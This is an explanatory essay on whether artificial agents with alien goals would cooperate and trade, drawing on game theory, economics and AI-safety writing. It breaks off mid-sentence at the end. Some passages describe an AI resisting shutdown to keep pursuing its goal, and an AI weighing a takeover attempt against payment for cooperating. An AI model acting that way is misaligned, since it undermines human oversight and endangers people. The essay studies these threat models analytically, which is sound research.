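# Whether artificial agents with non-human motives can be expected to cooperate and trade

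## The question and the argument for expecting cooperation

Whether artificial agents with non-human motives would cooperate and trade is a question for game theory, economics and AI safety. People who want different things trade every day, and they mostly keep their agreements and avoid fights. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains much of this, and economics and evolutionary biology explain more. Researchers developed those explanations for people, firms, states and animals. Developers now build software that pursues goals over many steps and interacts with other such software, and it is unclear how much of the existing theory applies to it.

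An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, a language-model system or a hypothetical superintelligence. An agent's final goals are those it pursues for their own sake, not as a means to something else. Non-human motives are final goals or dispositions that need not include sympathy, fairness, honour, fear of death or other common human concerns. Agents without such concerns may not cooperate at all if human cooperation depends mainly on them, but may cooperate quite well if it depends mainly on incentives.

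### Paperclips, thumbtacks and 100 tonnes of metal

An artificial agent A might want only paperclips, as many as possible, while another agent, B, wants only thumbtacks. Neither cares about the other or its product. If both can use the same 100 tonnes of metal, every tonne that A turns into paperclips is unavailable to B.

The paperclip AI is an old example in AI safety. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 version, an AI with "the final goal of maximizing the manufacture of paperclips". The pairing with thumbtacks comes from *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a paperclip AI built by humans meets a thumbtack AI built by aliens. Alexander gives them several reasons not to fight, none of which depends on kindness. Either might lose everything. Weapons use up resources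 that could have gone into production, and a weakened winner would be vulnerable to a third party. The loser might destroy what they were fighting over. And two very good predictors could work out beforehand who would win, which would make fighting rather pointless. Instead, they could split the universe or, if the paperclip AI had a 60% chance of victory, both rewrite themselves into one successor that pursues clips and tacks in a 60-40 mix.

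Game theorists use payoffs to say what "better off" means for such agents. A payoff is a number that represents how well an outcome serves an agent's goals, so A's payoff depends on clips and B's on tacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* recounts that in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson redefined utility, which payoffs measure, as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently makes more probable, with no reference to feelings. Many theorists still prefer that definition because it lets the theory cover a bear, a bee, a firm or a country as well as a person. The agent has to be able to rank outcomes, work out which actions lead to which outcomes, and pick the action that does best given what the others do. It need not deliberate consciously, because dispositions built by natural, cultural or market selection are enough.

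An improvement for all parties is a change that gives every agent a higher payoff by its own measure. (Economists also use a slightly weaker standard, the Pareto improvement, in which at least one party gains and none loses.) We can recognise an improvement for all parties without deciding how many clips are worth a tack. If A and B each hold 50 tonnes of identical metal, redistributing it can't help both, because more for one means less for the other. But if they are fighting over the metal and destroying a third of it, both can gain by stopping.

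### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose A and B have agreed to take half the metal each. Each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep the deal or raid the other's half. A tonne makes 600,000 clips or 600,000 tacks, and every ten million made counts as one point of payoff. If both keep the deal, each makes 30 million and scores 3. If only one raids, the victim scores 0 and the raider scores 5 rather than 6, because the raid destroys some metal. If both raid, they use most of the metal for attack and defence, and each scores 1. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

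| | B keeps the deal | B raids |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A raids | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the deal, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by raiding. If B raids, A gets 0 by keeping the deal and 1 by raiding. So A does better by raiding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore raid and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept the deal.

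This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, raiding) whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

A strategy is an agent's complete plan for responding to whatever the others might do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Mutual raiding is an equilibrium because an agent that switched to keeping the deal by itself would drop from 1 to 0. If both agents keep the deal, either could go from 3 to 5 by raiding, so mutual deal-keeping is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but it may be an outcome that no agent likes.

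The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that agents who rationally and independently pursue any goals may all achieve less than if they had not. The problem doesn't require selfishness, and even two charities devoted to different diseases could face it. In the entry's example, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must choose between keeping a cap and handing it over. Each does better by keeping the cap, whatever the other does, but both would be better off swapping than if both kept their caps. Any market has to overcome this problem or avoid it.

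### Cooperation and its neighbours

Cooperation means acting so that all parties to a dealing do better than if each had pursued its own immediate advantage. It is the upper left cell of the table. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) use a similar idea in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, where agents seek ways to improve their joint welfare. Neither definition specifies the agents' motives, which distinguishes cooperation from several things that look like it.

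Shared goals are one reason for agents to cooperate. If agents A and B both wanted paperclips, A could give B its metal and lose nothing by it. Dafoe and colleagues place situations on a spectrum from pure common interest to pure conflict, with a broad middle range of mixed motives. Cooperation is impossible only in pure conflict. But agents with the same goal can still fail to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this miscoordination, and uses "conflict" for failures to cooperate that arise because agents' goals differ. It treats collusion separately, as cooperation that outsiders do not want, such as between supposed competitors in a market.

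Altruism would mean that A valued thumbtacks because B wants them. If each agent counted the other's points as its own, each would get 6 when both kept the deal, 5 when only one raided, and 2 when both raided. Each would then do best by keeping the deal whatever the other did, so there would be no dilemma. The argument for expecting cooperation is supposed to work for agents that don't value each other's goals this way.

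The standard example of a coordination problem is the stag hunt, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. Two hunters can catch a deer together, or each can catch a hare alone. Each prefers a share of the deer, but a hunter whose partner leaves gets nothing. A hunter who was certain the partner would stay would therefore keep hunting the deer. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, certainty that its partner will keep the deal gives an agent a reason to raid.

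Peace can come about without cooperation. B might leave the metal alone because A has disarmed it. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people who fear that others will strike first have reason to strike first themselves, and that only a ruler strong enough to punish every broken promise can stop them. Such a ruler may well make cooperation possible among the subjects. But peace between the ruler and a subject need not involve cooperation, and the subject may be much worse off than under a fair bargain.

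Agents can also stay at peace by avoiding each other. In an "optional" version of the dilemma, A and B can also walk away to poorer deposits, and each scores 2 if either does. Mutual raiding is then no longer an equilibrium, because an agent that expects a raid would rather leave. Both walking away is an equilibrium, in which nobody fights but each agent scores one point less than it would have from the deal. A long record of few wars is therefore only weak evidence of cooperation.

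### The argument in six premises

The case for expecting artificial agents to cooperate draws on several literatures. It comes down to six premises.

1. Agents with unlike goals can find deals that benefit both. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of the simplest games, with two players and two moves each, in which the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games contain some common interest. A third player usually adds more, since two of the three can cooperate against the other. For A and B, a deal might save metal that a fight would destroy, or, if some of the metal suits clips and some suits tacks, send each kind to the agent that makes more of it.

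2. Neither does better by taking. Conquest has a price in equipment, losses, retaliation and forgone trade. The premise is that for both agents this price exceeds whatever conquest would bring over and above the deal. It concerns the decision to deal at all; whether an agent honours a deal it has already made comes under premise 4.

3. Bargaining usually succeeds, because fighting is costly. A and B might settle on 50 tonnes each, or on 60 and 40, and each would like the division that favours it. But a fight destroys part of what they are fighting over, so some divisions leave both better off than war would (the bargaining model of war makes this exact), and agents that can see this will normally settle on one of them.

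4. Deals are kept, through repetition or binding commitment. In a single round of the dilemma a promise changes nothing, since raiding pays regardless. If A and B expect to share new metal every year, a raid today can cost the raider its partner tomorrow. Alternatively, something may remove the option of cheating or make it expensive. Dafoe and colleagues list reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware among the devices that can do this.

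5. Selection favours agents that behave this way. Selection is any process by which some kinds of agent are copied or kept more than others, through reproduction, training or the market. If agents that strike and keep good deals prosper, there should be more of them later on. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), for example, models AI lineages whose reproduction depends on how humans respond to them, and finds that humans can give AI an evolutionary incentive to benefit them, provided that human help goes only to AI that behaves as people intend.

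6. None of this needs human motives. The reasons behind the other five premises are payoffs, costs, expectations and rates of copying. If those reasons are sound for two merchants, they should be sound for A and B.

A given deal requires all of the first four premises to hold. Premise 5 is about whole populations over time. If it failed, two existing agents would still have the same reasons to deal, but we would have less reason to expect agents of that kind to be common.

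Several writers find this kind of reasoning persuasive. Thompson, an economist, argues that incentives can restrain even a superintelligence indifferent to human welfare. The Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* describes civilisation as increasingly favouring voluntary cooperation, and *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that humans and AI can reach stable and mutually beneficial equilibria. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein grants that most conflicts do not end in war but thinks the usual causes of peace may be missing between AI and humans. Thompson and Goldstein both write about AI facing humans, so their conclusions apply to a pair like A and B only by analogy.

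### Three kinds of artificial agent

"Artificial agent" can mean a program in a simulation, often a few lines of code that follow a rule such as "keep the deal until the other side raids". The experimenter defines success by setting the payoffs. In evolutionary versions of the prisoner's dilemma, members of a population play one another repeatedly, and those with higher scores leave more copies. Researchers can run millions of rounds and see exactly why a rule won, but the result may not apply to more complicated agents.

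Present language-model agents are built on models trained on large amounts of text, and they act through tools such as web browsers and trading software. Hammond and colleagues reported in early 2025 that groups of advanced AI agents already handled tasks ranging from trading million-dollar assets to recommending actions to commanders in battle. The final goals of such agents, if they have any, are much harder to state than A's. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) leaves open whether they will value other agents purely as means or for their own sake, perhaps because of ideas learned from their training text. Because the same model can run as many copies, it is also not obvious where one agent ends and another begins.

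These systems also don't reliably choose the action with the best payoff. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested language models in a "harmony game", where cooperating is each player's best move whatever the other does. The models without extended reasoning cooperated only about 60% of the time on average, even though they had nothing to gain by defecting. So when a model of this type defects in a prisoner's dilemma, it may have calculated its advantage or it may have misread the game.

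A and B are hypothetical superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than the best humans. Writers usually give them one clean final goal and near-perfect calculation, which suits game theory but may not describe anything developers will build. Claims about superintelligences rest on models and arguments, while the experiments use simulations and current language models. Dafoe and colleagues expect machines to deal with each other very differently from how people do. Machines may exchange far more information and choose more rationally, but they may also cope badly with partners whose strategies are unfamiliar.

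## Which motives leave room for a deal

With the same payoffs, A and B would face the same dilemma over the metal if A wanted cathedrals and B wanted hospitals, rather than things as odd as paperclips and thumbtacks. The structure of a motive matters more than its object: how quickly extra metal loses its value to an agent, what the agent would risk to get more, and whether it minds the other one doing well. A clip maker and a tack maker may have plenty to offer each other, while two human collectors may have nothing to trade if each cares only about owning the larger collection.

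Strange motives make an agent harder to predict. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* acknowledges this about AI systems, but treats it as a separate concern from the claim that alien motives would be deadly.

### Almost any goal, but the same resources

The idea that a very intelligent agent might want only paperclips rests on the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's (2012) claim in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which an agent can use in pursuit of any goal. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for a complicated goal, and an agent with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it can't be used to predict which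 goals developers will actually produce.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. Bostrom's answer draws partly on David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire, but it doesn't depend on Hume being right. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Such a person may well be irrational, but he could still plan very well. An AI could likewise plan very well and lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires.

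*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic for a different reason. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in. That seems plausible for animals. For artificial agents, the argument is relevant to which goals are likely, but it doesn't settle whether the values that come with their intelligence would be friendly.

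Goals may also change. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an AI revising its goal as a point moving through a space of possible goals. If orthogonality holds, the point could stop almost anywhere. If a strong form of moral realism holds, it would always stop at the one true morality. There might also be an intermediate number of stopping points. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong thesis, that almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak one, that each such pairing is possible in at least one environment. The weak thesis is enough to make agents like A and B worth considering.

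Agents with very different final goals may still want many of the same means. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, and his list of useful means includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), had already described such tendencies as "drives" that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a chess robot that, if its designers were careless, would resist being switched off because it could then no longer play chess. It would also want space, time, energy and matter, without caring whom it hurt to get them.

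Convergence gives A and B both a means to trade and a reason to fight. A doesn't value tacks in themselves, and B doesn't value clips, but both can use metal, energy and computing time, so they can exchange these resources with each other. They can also come into conflict, because both want the same metal. Two agents with truly unrelated needs would have less to fight over, but also less to trade.

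Convergence has exceptions. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found the original arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to formalize them mathematically. Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition is about an agent with no serious rivals. With rivals, he says, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways nobody yet fully understands. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, discusses one such complication, which is that an AI has less reason to start a conflict it might well lose. On his account, the likelihood of aggression depends mainly on how the expected value of cooperating compares with the values of winning and losing.

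### Half for certain, or a fight for all of it

Suppose A and B can either split the 100 tonnes evenly or fight for all of it. Each has an even chance of winning, and the fight destroys 10 tonnes, so the winner gets 90 and the loser gets nothing. Each agent compares the value of a certain 50 tonnes with the expected value of fighting, which is the average of what 90 tonnes and nothing are worth to it. The table makes this comparison for four goals. The last column gives the guaranteed share above which the agent would rather settle than fight, if the rival gets the rest.

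| Value to the agent | Certain half | Fight | Settles for more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to its metal | 50 | 45 | 45 tonnes |
| Levels off (square root of its metal) | 7.1 | 4.7 | 22.5 tonnes |
| Counts only metal above 80 tonnes | 0 | 5 | 85 tonnes |
| Its own metal minus the rival's | 0 | 0 | 50 tonnes |

An agent that values metal in proportion to the amount it gets narrowly prefers the split. If its chance of winning rose to 60%, fighting would be worth 54 tonnes to it, so it would reject an even split but still accept 55 tonnes.

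When each extra tonne adds less value than the last, an agent has a strong reason to prefer an even split to a fight. To this agent, 100 tonnes are worth only twice as much as 25, so it has little to gain from a second half and a lot to lose from ending up with nothing. It would need about a 75% chance of victory before it preferred to fight. An agent does its best projects first and the ones left over are worth less, which Yass (2024), in *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, gives as a general reason to expect goals of this shape. Shulman suggests building AI systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* warns that refusing to satisfy such demands can needlessly turn a cooperative situation into an adversarial one.

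However, an agent with a modest goal may still want a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. It would do this only as long as acquiring more had no downside that mattered to it. Such an agent might take every unclaimed tonne but have no wish to fight B for the rest.

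The agent with a threshold might need 80 tonnes to build its factory, so that only metal beyond that becomes clips. Half the metal is then worthless to it, and it prefers to fight. But there is a better option than either. If two such agents toss a coin for the whole 100 tonnes, each has an even chance of 20 useful tonnes, worth 10 on average, which is twice what fighting offers. So they do have a deal available, just not a division. (The loser has to hand over the metal after the toss, which is a commitment problem.)

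Yass describes a much more extreme case, an agent whose utility doubles with each extra unit of resources. It has taken the whole Earth except for one townhouse, whose owner can destroy the universe if anyone attacks. The agent attacks with a one in eighty billion chance of success. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the owner could still bargain by offering a lottery with slightly better odds than the raid, on condition that the agent gives up everything if it loses. Another commenter noted that agents this willing to gamble will usually have ruined themselves before anyone has to deal with them.

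If A and B each value their own metal minus the other's, they have nothing to trade. A 60–40 split is worth 20 to one and −20 to the other, and their values add up to zero whatever happens. So no deal can make both better off, even one that saves the 10 tonnes a fight would destroy. Each is indifferent between an even split and a fight, and would rather fight than accept 49 tonnes. This is the pure conflict at the far end of the spectrum that Dafoe and colleagues describe, and it requires both agents to be rivalrous. If A is rivalrous but B simply wants tacks, a split of 52 tonnes for A and 48 for B suits both, because A gets more than B, and B gets more than the 45 tonnes it could expect from fighting.

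### Degrees of rivalry, and spite

An agent can be partly rivalrous. Suppose each agent values an outcome at its own metal minus *k* times the rival's. With *k* = 0 it doesn't care about the rival, and with *k* = 1 it is the rivalrous agent in the table. At *k* = ½ an even split is worth 25 and a fight 22.5, so the agent still prefers to split. The values of two agents with the same *k* add up to (1 − *k*) times the metal that survives, so both can gain from saving metal as long as *k* is below 1.

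When *k* rises above 1, the value of an even split becomes negative. At *k* = 2 an even split is worth −50 and a fight −45, so the agent prefers the fight because it destroys metal. This is spite, meaning that the agent values harm to the other more than an equal gain of its own. Two such agents could still do better than fighting by agreeing to scrap all 100 tonnes, which would leave each at zero. That deal would technically benefit both, but it is not the kind of deal the argument for cooperation is meant to support.

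Human motives can leave less room for a deal than a paperclip maximiser's. Bostrom observes that people gather much of their wealth for social reasons such as status, which depends largely on having more than others. A paperclip maximiser doesn't care how much it has relative to others. It would take another agent's metal if that led to more paperclips, but it wouldn't give up any paperclips just to see that agent fail.

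An agent may also object to what a rival makes without objecting to the rival. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, describe an AI that values blue paperclips and counts each red one as a loss. If A were such an AI and B made red clips, B's success would be bad for A, much as it would be for a spiteful agent, but B could remove A's objection by switching to another colour. If B won't switch, A may have reason to refuse even a profitable trade, because B would spend its gains on more red clips. Pan (2026), in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, raises the same problem for humans, who might decline to pay an AI that would use the payment for something they find abhorrent.

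Spite can even be useful when it is conditional. In his talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might give itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then show others that it has done so. A rival that knew this would have a reason to leave the agent alone, as long as the agent had no wish to hurt rivals that did.

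### Patience, risk and whose paperclips

Patience affects whether an agent prefers a deal or a fight when the two bring benefits at different times. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present weight of a benefit arriving one round later. If a deal gives A 50 tonnes next round, while a fight worth 45 tonnes to A would settle everything today, an agent whose value is proportional to the amount it gets prefers the deal only if its discount factor is above 0.9. At 0.8, the deal is worth only 40 now. If instead the deal delivers at once and conquest takes years to prepare, impatience favours peace. Patience therefore doesn't always favour cooperation, although it usually does when the same agents meet repeatedly. It also affects what an agent will accept in exchange. Pan expects AIs with short-sighted aims to prefer something they can consume soon, and ambitious ones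 to want influence over the long run.

An agent's attitude to risk depends mostly on how much it values additional resources. If each extra unit adds less value than the last, the agent avoids gambles with its resources, and if each adds more, it seeks them out. (Some theories also let an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes even if it values every unit equally.) Thornley and MacAskill show how much this can change what humans must offer for peace. They imagine an AI that believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promise if it cooperates instead. The AI values *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), which rises quickly and then levels off just below 1. Attempting takeover is therefore worth about 0.5 to it, and a promise of roughly $394 is worth slightly more. If value were proportional to resources, humans would have to offer more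 than half the universe even if the AI fully trusted them to pay.

The curve can be much flatter at the start and still leave room for a deal. Replacing 0.01 with 0.000001 raises the price to about $3.94 million. But both prices depend on the AI thinking payment is more likely than victory. If the two percentages were swapped, no sum would be enough. An overly cautious agent can also prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a fairly likely $394 for working.

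Agents with opposite attitudes to risk can trade risk. In a story by Yass, two friends, Amicus and Vespasian, have an even chance of ending up with 10 gold pieces each or 40 each. Vespasian promises Amicus 5 pieces if they are poor, and Amicus promises Vespasian 5 if they are rich. If Amicus values gold at the square root of the amount and Vespasian at its square, the deal raises the average value of the outcome from 4.74 to 4.89 for Amicus and from 850 to 1,025 for Vespasian.

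It also matters whether A wants paperclips to exist or wants to make them itself. If any clip will do, A can hire B to make some, and a second paperclip agent of the same kind would be an ally. If each agent counts only the clips it made itself, two agents that seem to share a goal compete for the same raw material, and neither has any use for the other's factory. This distinction matters in practice for AI systems that run as many copies. Thornley and MacAskill put the daily wage that corresponds to $394 at about 10 cents. Paying one copy is enough to win over all of them if every copy cares as much about money that goes to the others as about its own, but if each cares only about its own money, every copy needs its own 10 cents. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying them all, since it is cheap and works in either case.

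### The True Prisoner's Dilemma

People new to the prisoner's dilemma often feel that the players should simply cooperate. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that the usual story invites this reaction by mistake. Readers have to pretend that they don't care about the other prisoner, which people can't really do. Their sympathy, honour and sense of fairness change the payoffs.

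Yudkowsky's version of the prisoner's dilemma removes sympathy between the players. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. People can get it only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which can use the same substance to make paperclips. Each side has one chance to seize more of the substance for itself, but doing so destroys some of it.

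| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser seizes |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 clips | 0 lives, 3 clips |
| Humans seize | 3 billion lives, 0 clips | 1 billion lives, 1 clip |

The paperclip maximiser feels no pleasure, pain or betrayal. Seizing seems the right choice for the humans to most readers, because cooperating would sacrifice a billion people for two paperclips. But the maximiser faces a choice with the same structure, and if both sides seize, both do worse than if they had cooperated.

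An early commenter objected that the numbers in a payoff table should already include everything a player cares about, sympathy included. Yudkowsky replied that this was the point, since the usual story fails to convey it to beginners. The example therefore corrects an intuition without adding to the mathematics. Full altruism would remove the dilemma here, as it did for A and B, but partial sympathy is enough. Suppose each billion lives and each clip counts as one point, and each player adds a fraction *s* of the other's points to its own. If the other side cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2*s* and seizing is worth 3. If the other side seizes, cooperating is worth 3*s* and seizing is worth 1 + *s*. Once *s* is above one half, cooperating is better in both cases and the dilemma is gone. We may therefore learn little about agents with no sympathy from experiments in which people cooperate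 for small sums.

A paperclip maximiser may still be able to cooperate. Yudkowsky's example rules out the ordinary means of securing cooperation. The two sides have never met and never will again, so neither has a reputation to protect. The maximiser cares only about clips in its own universe, so humans can't offer to make clips in theirs or threaten to destroy them. A and B are under no such restrictions. In Yudkowsky's example, each side makes a single move against a stranger, and even there he doesn't recommend defecting. When a reader assumed that he did, he answered, "I didn't say I would defect." Whether two agents that can predict each other have a reason to cooperate in one round is a separate question from whether they like each other.

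### Agents without a stable goal

All of this assumes that an agent has a goal and keeps it. Present AI models may not. Pan describes two ways in which a model's values can be incoherent. It may act as if it had different goals under different prompts, in different tasks or in different copies, or its apparent goals may shift over time. Some future systems may be what she calls kludges, bundles of messy drives that depend heavily on context. An agent like that has no single value curve to put in the table. (Researchers have tried to measure the preferences of current models, with mixed results.)

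Omohundro thought that competition would push agents with inconsistent preferences to become consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can keep driving in circles, and others can charge for each leg of the trip. He expected a system that can rewrite itself to remove such weaknesses before anyone found them. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet clever exploiters loses little by being somewhat inconsistent and saves the effort of correcting itself.

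Pan thinks that a deal requires only that the AI behave better when offered one and respond to whether the other side follows through. Rocks and calculators don't meet these conditions, but a fairly incoherent AI could. Pan also told Transformer, for its article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, that the AI doesn't need an inner life. Thornley and MacAskill likewise think that an AI with messy preferences could be open to deals, so long as it generally prefers a high chance of a modest payment to a lower chance of conquest.

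This reply works best for small, quick exchanges. For more valuable deals, Pan suggests that the AI may also need to pursue goals consistently, understand its own situation and reason well about what others will do. She also warns that a kludge may work less well when someone offers it unfamiliar incentives, because its abilities developed around the drives that training gave it. A long-term agreement also requires the AI's goals to stay stable. If a model pursues clips today and tacks next month, B can pay it for work it finishes this afternoon but has little reason to rely on its promises for next year.

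## Gains from trade between agents that want different things

Gains from trade are the amount by which an exchange leaves its parties better off, each by its own standards. An exchange can produce gains without producing any new goods. Suppose the 100 tonnes of metal are 50 tonnes of soft wire and 50 tonnes of hard steel, and A and B each hold half of each. A tonne of wire makes 600,000 clips or 200,000 tacks, and a tonne of hard steel makes 200,000 clips or 600,000 tacks. Without trade, each agent can make 20 million of its product. If A swaps its hard steel for B's wire, each can make 30 million.

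This works because A and B value the two metals differently. A would give up to three tonnes of hard steel for a tonne of wire, and B would accept as little as a third of a tonne of steel for it. Any rate between those two leaves both better off. Two paperclip makers with the same holdings would have no reason to swap, since both would want the wire. So as long as neither agent minds the other doing well, different goals give them more to trade.

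### Comparative advantage

Agents can also gain by dividing up work, even when one of them is better at everything. In an hour, A can make 6 units of steel or 3 chips, and B can make 1 unit of steel or 2 chips. It may seem that B has nothing to offer. But A gives up 2 units of steel for every chip it makes, while B gives up only half a unit. B therefore has a comparative advantage in chips, meaning that it gives up less of the other good to make one. (The economist David Ricardo made this argument about English cloth and Portuguese wine in 1817.)

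Suppose each agent works 10 hours and, without trade, divides its time equally between steel and chips. With trade, B makes only chips, A spends 7 hours on steel and 3 on chips, and A gives B 8 units of steel for 8 chips.

| | Steel without trade | Steel with trade | Chips without trade | Chips with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 34 | 15 | 17 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 35 | 42 | 25 | 29 |

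Both agents end up with more steel and more chips without working longer. The price was one unit of steel per chip, but any price between 0.5 and 2 units would have left both better off. At 0.51 units, nearly all of the gain would go to A. So comparative advantage shows that a mutually beneficial price exists, but not that the agents will find it or that it will be fair.

If A became 100 times faster at making both goods, the range of prices would stay the same, because A would still give up 2 units of steel per chip. But A would have much less reason to trade. B can make at most 20 chips in its 10 hours, and buying them all at the lowest price saves A 30 units of steel, which A could now make in three minutes instead of five hours.

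### Identical copies

If two agents are copies of one model, and each can make either 6 units of steel or 3 chips an hour, both give up 2 units of steel for each chip they make. The only price both would accept is therefore 2 units of steel per chip, and trading at that price makes no difference to either. Identical copies have no comparative advantage, so any gains from dividing up their work have to come from specialisation and scale.

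Specialisation can help if switching tasks takes time. Suppose a copy needs an hour to set up for each product. In 10 hours, a copy working alone spends 2 hours on setup and 4 on each good, which gives it 24 units of steel and 12 chips. If one copy makes only steel and the other only chips, each saves an hour, and together they make 54 units of steel and 27 chips. If they share the output equally, each gets 27 units of steel and 13.5 chips.

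People also specialise because skills take years to learn and are hard to pass on. This may matter less for software, since one copy might send what it has learned to another as a file. Copies could still differ in which data they have loaded or which machines they are close to.

Scale helps when several agents can share a large investment. A furnace that takes 60 units of steel to build and saves each user 40 would leave one copy of an agent 20 units worse off, but two copies that share it gain 10 units each.

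Identical agents can also gain by sharing risk. Suppose two copies each run a mine that has an even chance of yielding 100 tonnes of metal or nothing, and each values metal at the square root of the amount it receives. Alone, each has an expected value of 5. If the mines succeed or fail independently, pooling the output and splitting it equally raises this to about 6. If the mines always fail together, pooling doesn't help. Copies of the same model may make the same mistakes at the same time, which would make pooling less useful than their number suggests.

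### Trade over values

Agents can also trade over things that neither of them owns. In *Moral Trade* (2015), Toby Ord describes trades that are possible because people have different moral views. Someone who eats meat but cares a lot about global poverty might agree to become vegetarian if a vegetarian who cares more about animals gives money to the poor. Each of them thinks the deal makes the world better. Two donors on opposite sides of a political campaign could also agree to give their money to a charity they both like, instead of cancelling each other out.

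The same reasoning applies to agents whose goals are strange rather than moral. The AI that counts red paperclips as a loss might give B as much as 10 tonnes of metal to stop making them. If changing colour is as bad for B as losing 1 tonne, both gain from any transfer between 1 and 10 tonnes.

Ord points out that the buyer in such a trade has to trust both that B will do what it promised and that B wouldn't have done it anyway. The second is hard to check even if the buyer can observe everything B does, because B might have been about to switch to blue for its own reasons. B might even start making red clips to be paid to stop, in which case the buyer's willingness to pay has made things worse.

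### What the argument takes for granted

The argument from comparative advantage compares trading with working alone. It assumes that property is secure and that trading itself takes few resources. It leaves out the options of seizing B's factory or replacing B, which a much stronger A might prefer.

Secure holdings matter more once the agents have specialised. Before trade, B made 5 units of steel for itself. After specialising, it has 20 chips and no steel. If A then refuses to trade one unit of steel per chip and offers only a quarter of a unit, B may have to accept, even though it would have been better off not specialising. If B foresees this commitment problem, it may keep making its own steel.

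Trade is worthwhile only if the gains exceed the transaction costs. If the fast version of A needs four minutes to find B, agree on a price and test the chips, it would rather make them itself. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically by searching, negotiating and transacting on people's behalf. Even with lower transaction costs, each side may not know what the other would accept.

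### Private information and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

An agent usually knows how much it values something but can only guess how much others do. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this uncertainty alone can prevent some beneficial trades, whatever the rules of bargaining.

Suppose B owns a machine that is worth *c* to B and *v* to A. Each number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each agent knows only its own. A sale can benefit both whenever *v* is greater than *c*. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no rules can satisfy all four of these conditions:

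- The machine changes hands whenever *v* is greater than *c*.
- Each agent does best by reporting its value honestly, if the other does.
- Neither agent expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to put in money.

Someone has to pay for the agents to report honestly. If A's payment depended on its own report, A would have a reason to understate *v*. One way to remove that reason is to charge A the lowest value it could have reported and still got the machine, which is *c*. Likewise, B has to receive the highest value it could have reported and still sold, which is *v*. If *v* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.3, A pays 0.3 and B receives 0.9, so someone has to supply the missing 0.6, which equals the whole gain from the sale.

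If a machine always goes to the agent who values it more, the average gain from trade is 1/6. These payments give each agent an average gain of 1/6, for a total of 1/3, which is twice the gain from trade. More refined payment rules are possible, but any that meet the first three conditions must also give each agent at least 1/6 on average.

Without a subsidy, some trades therefore have to fail. For values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best rules allow a sale only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. Call the difference *d*. Its density is 1 − *d* when it is positive, so the average gain under these rules is

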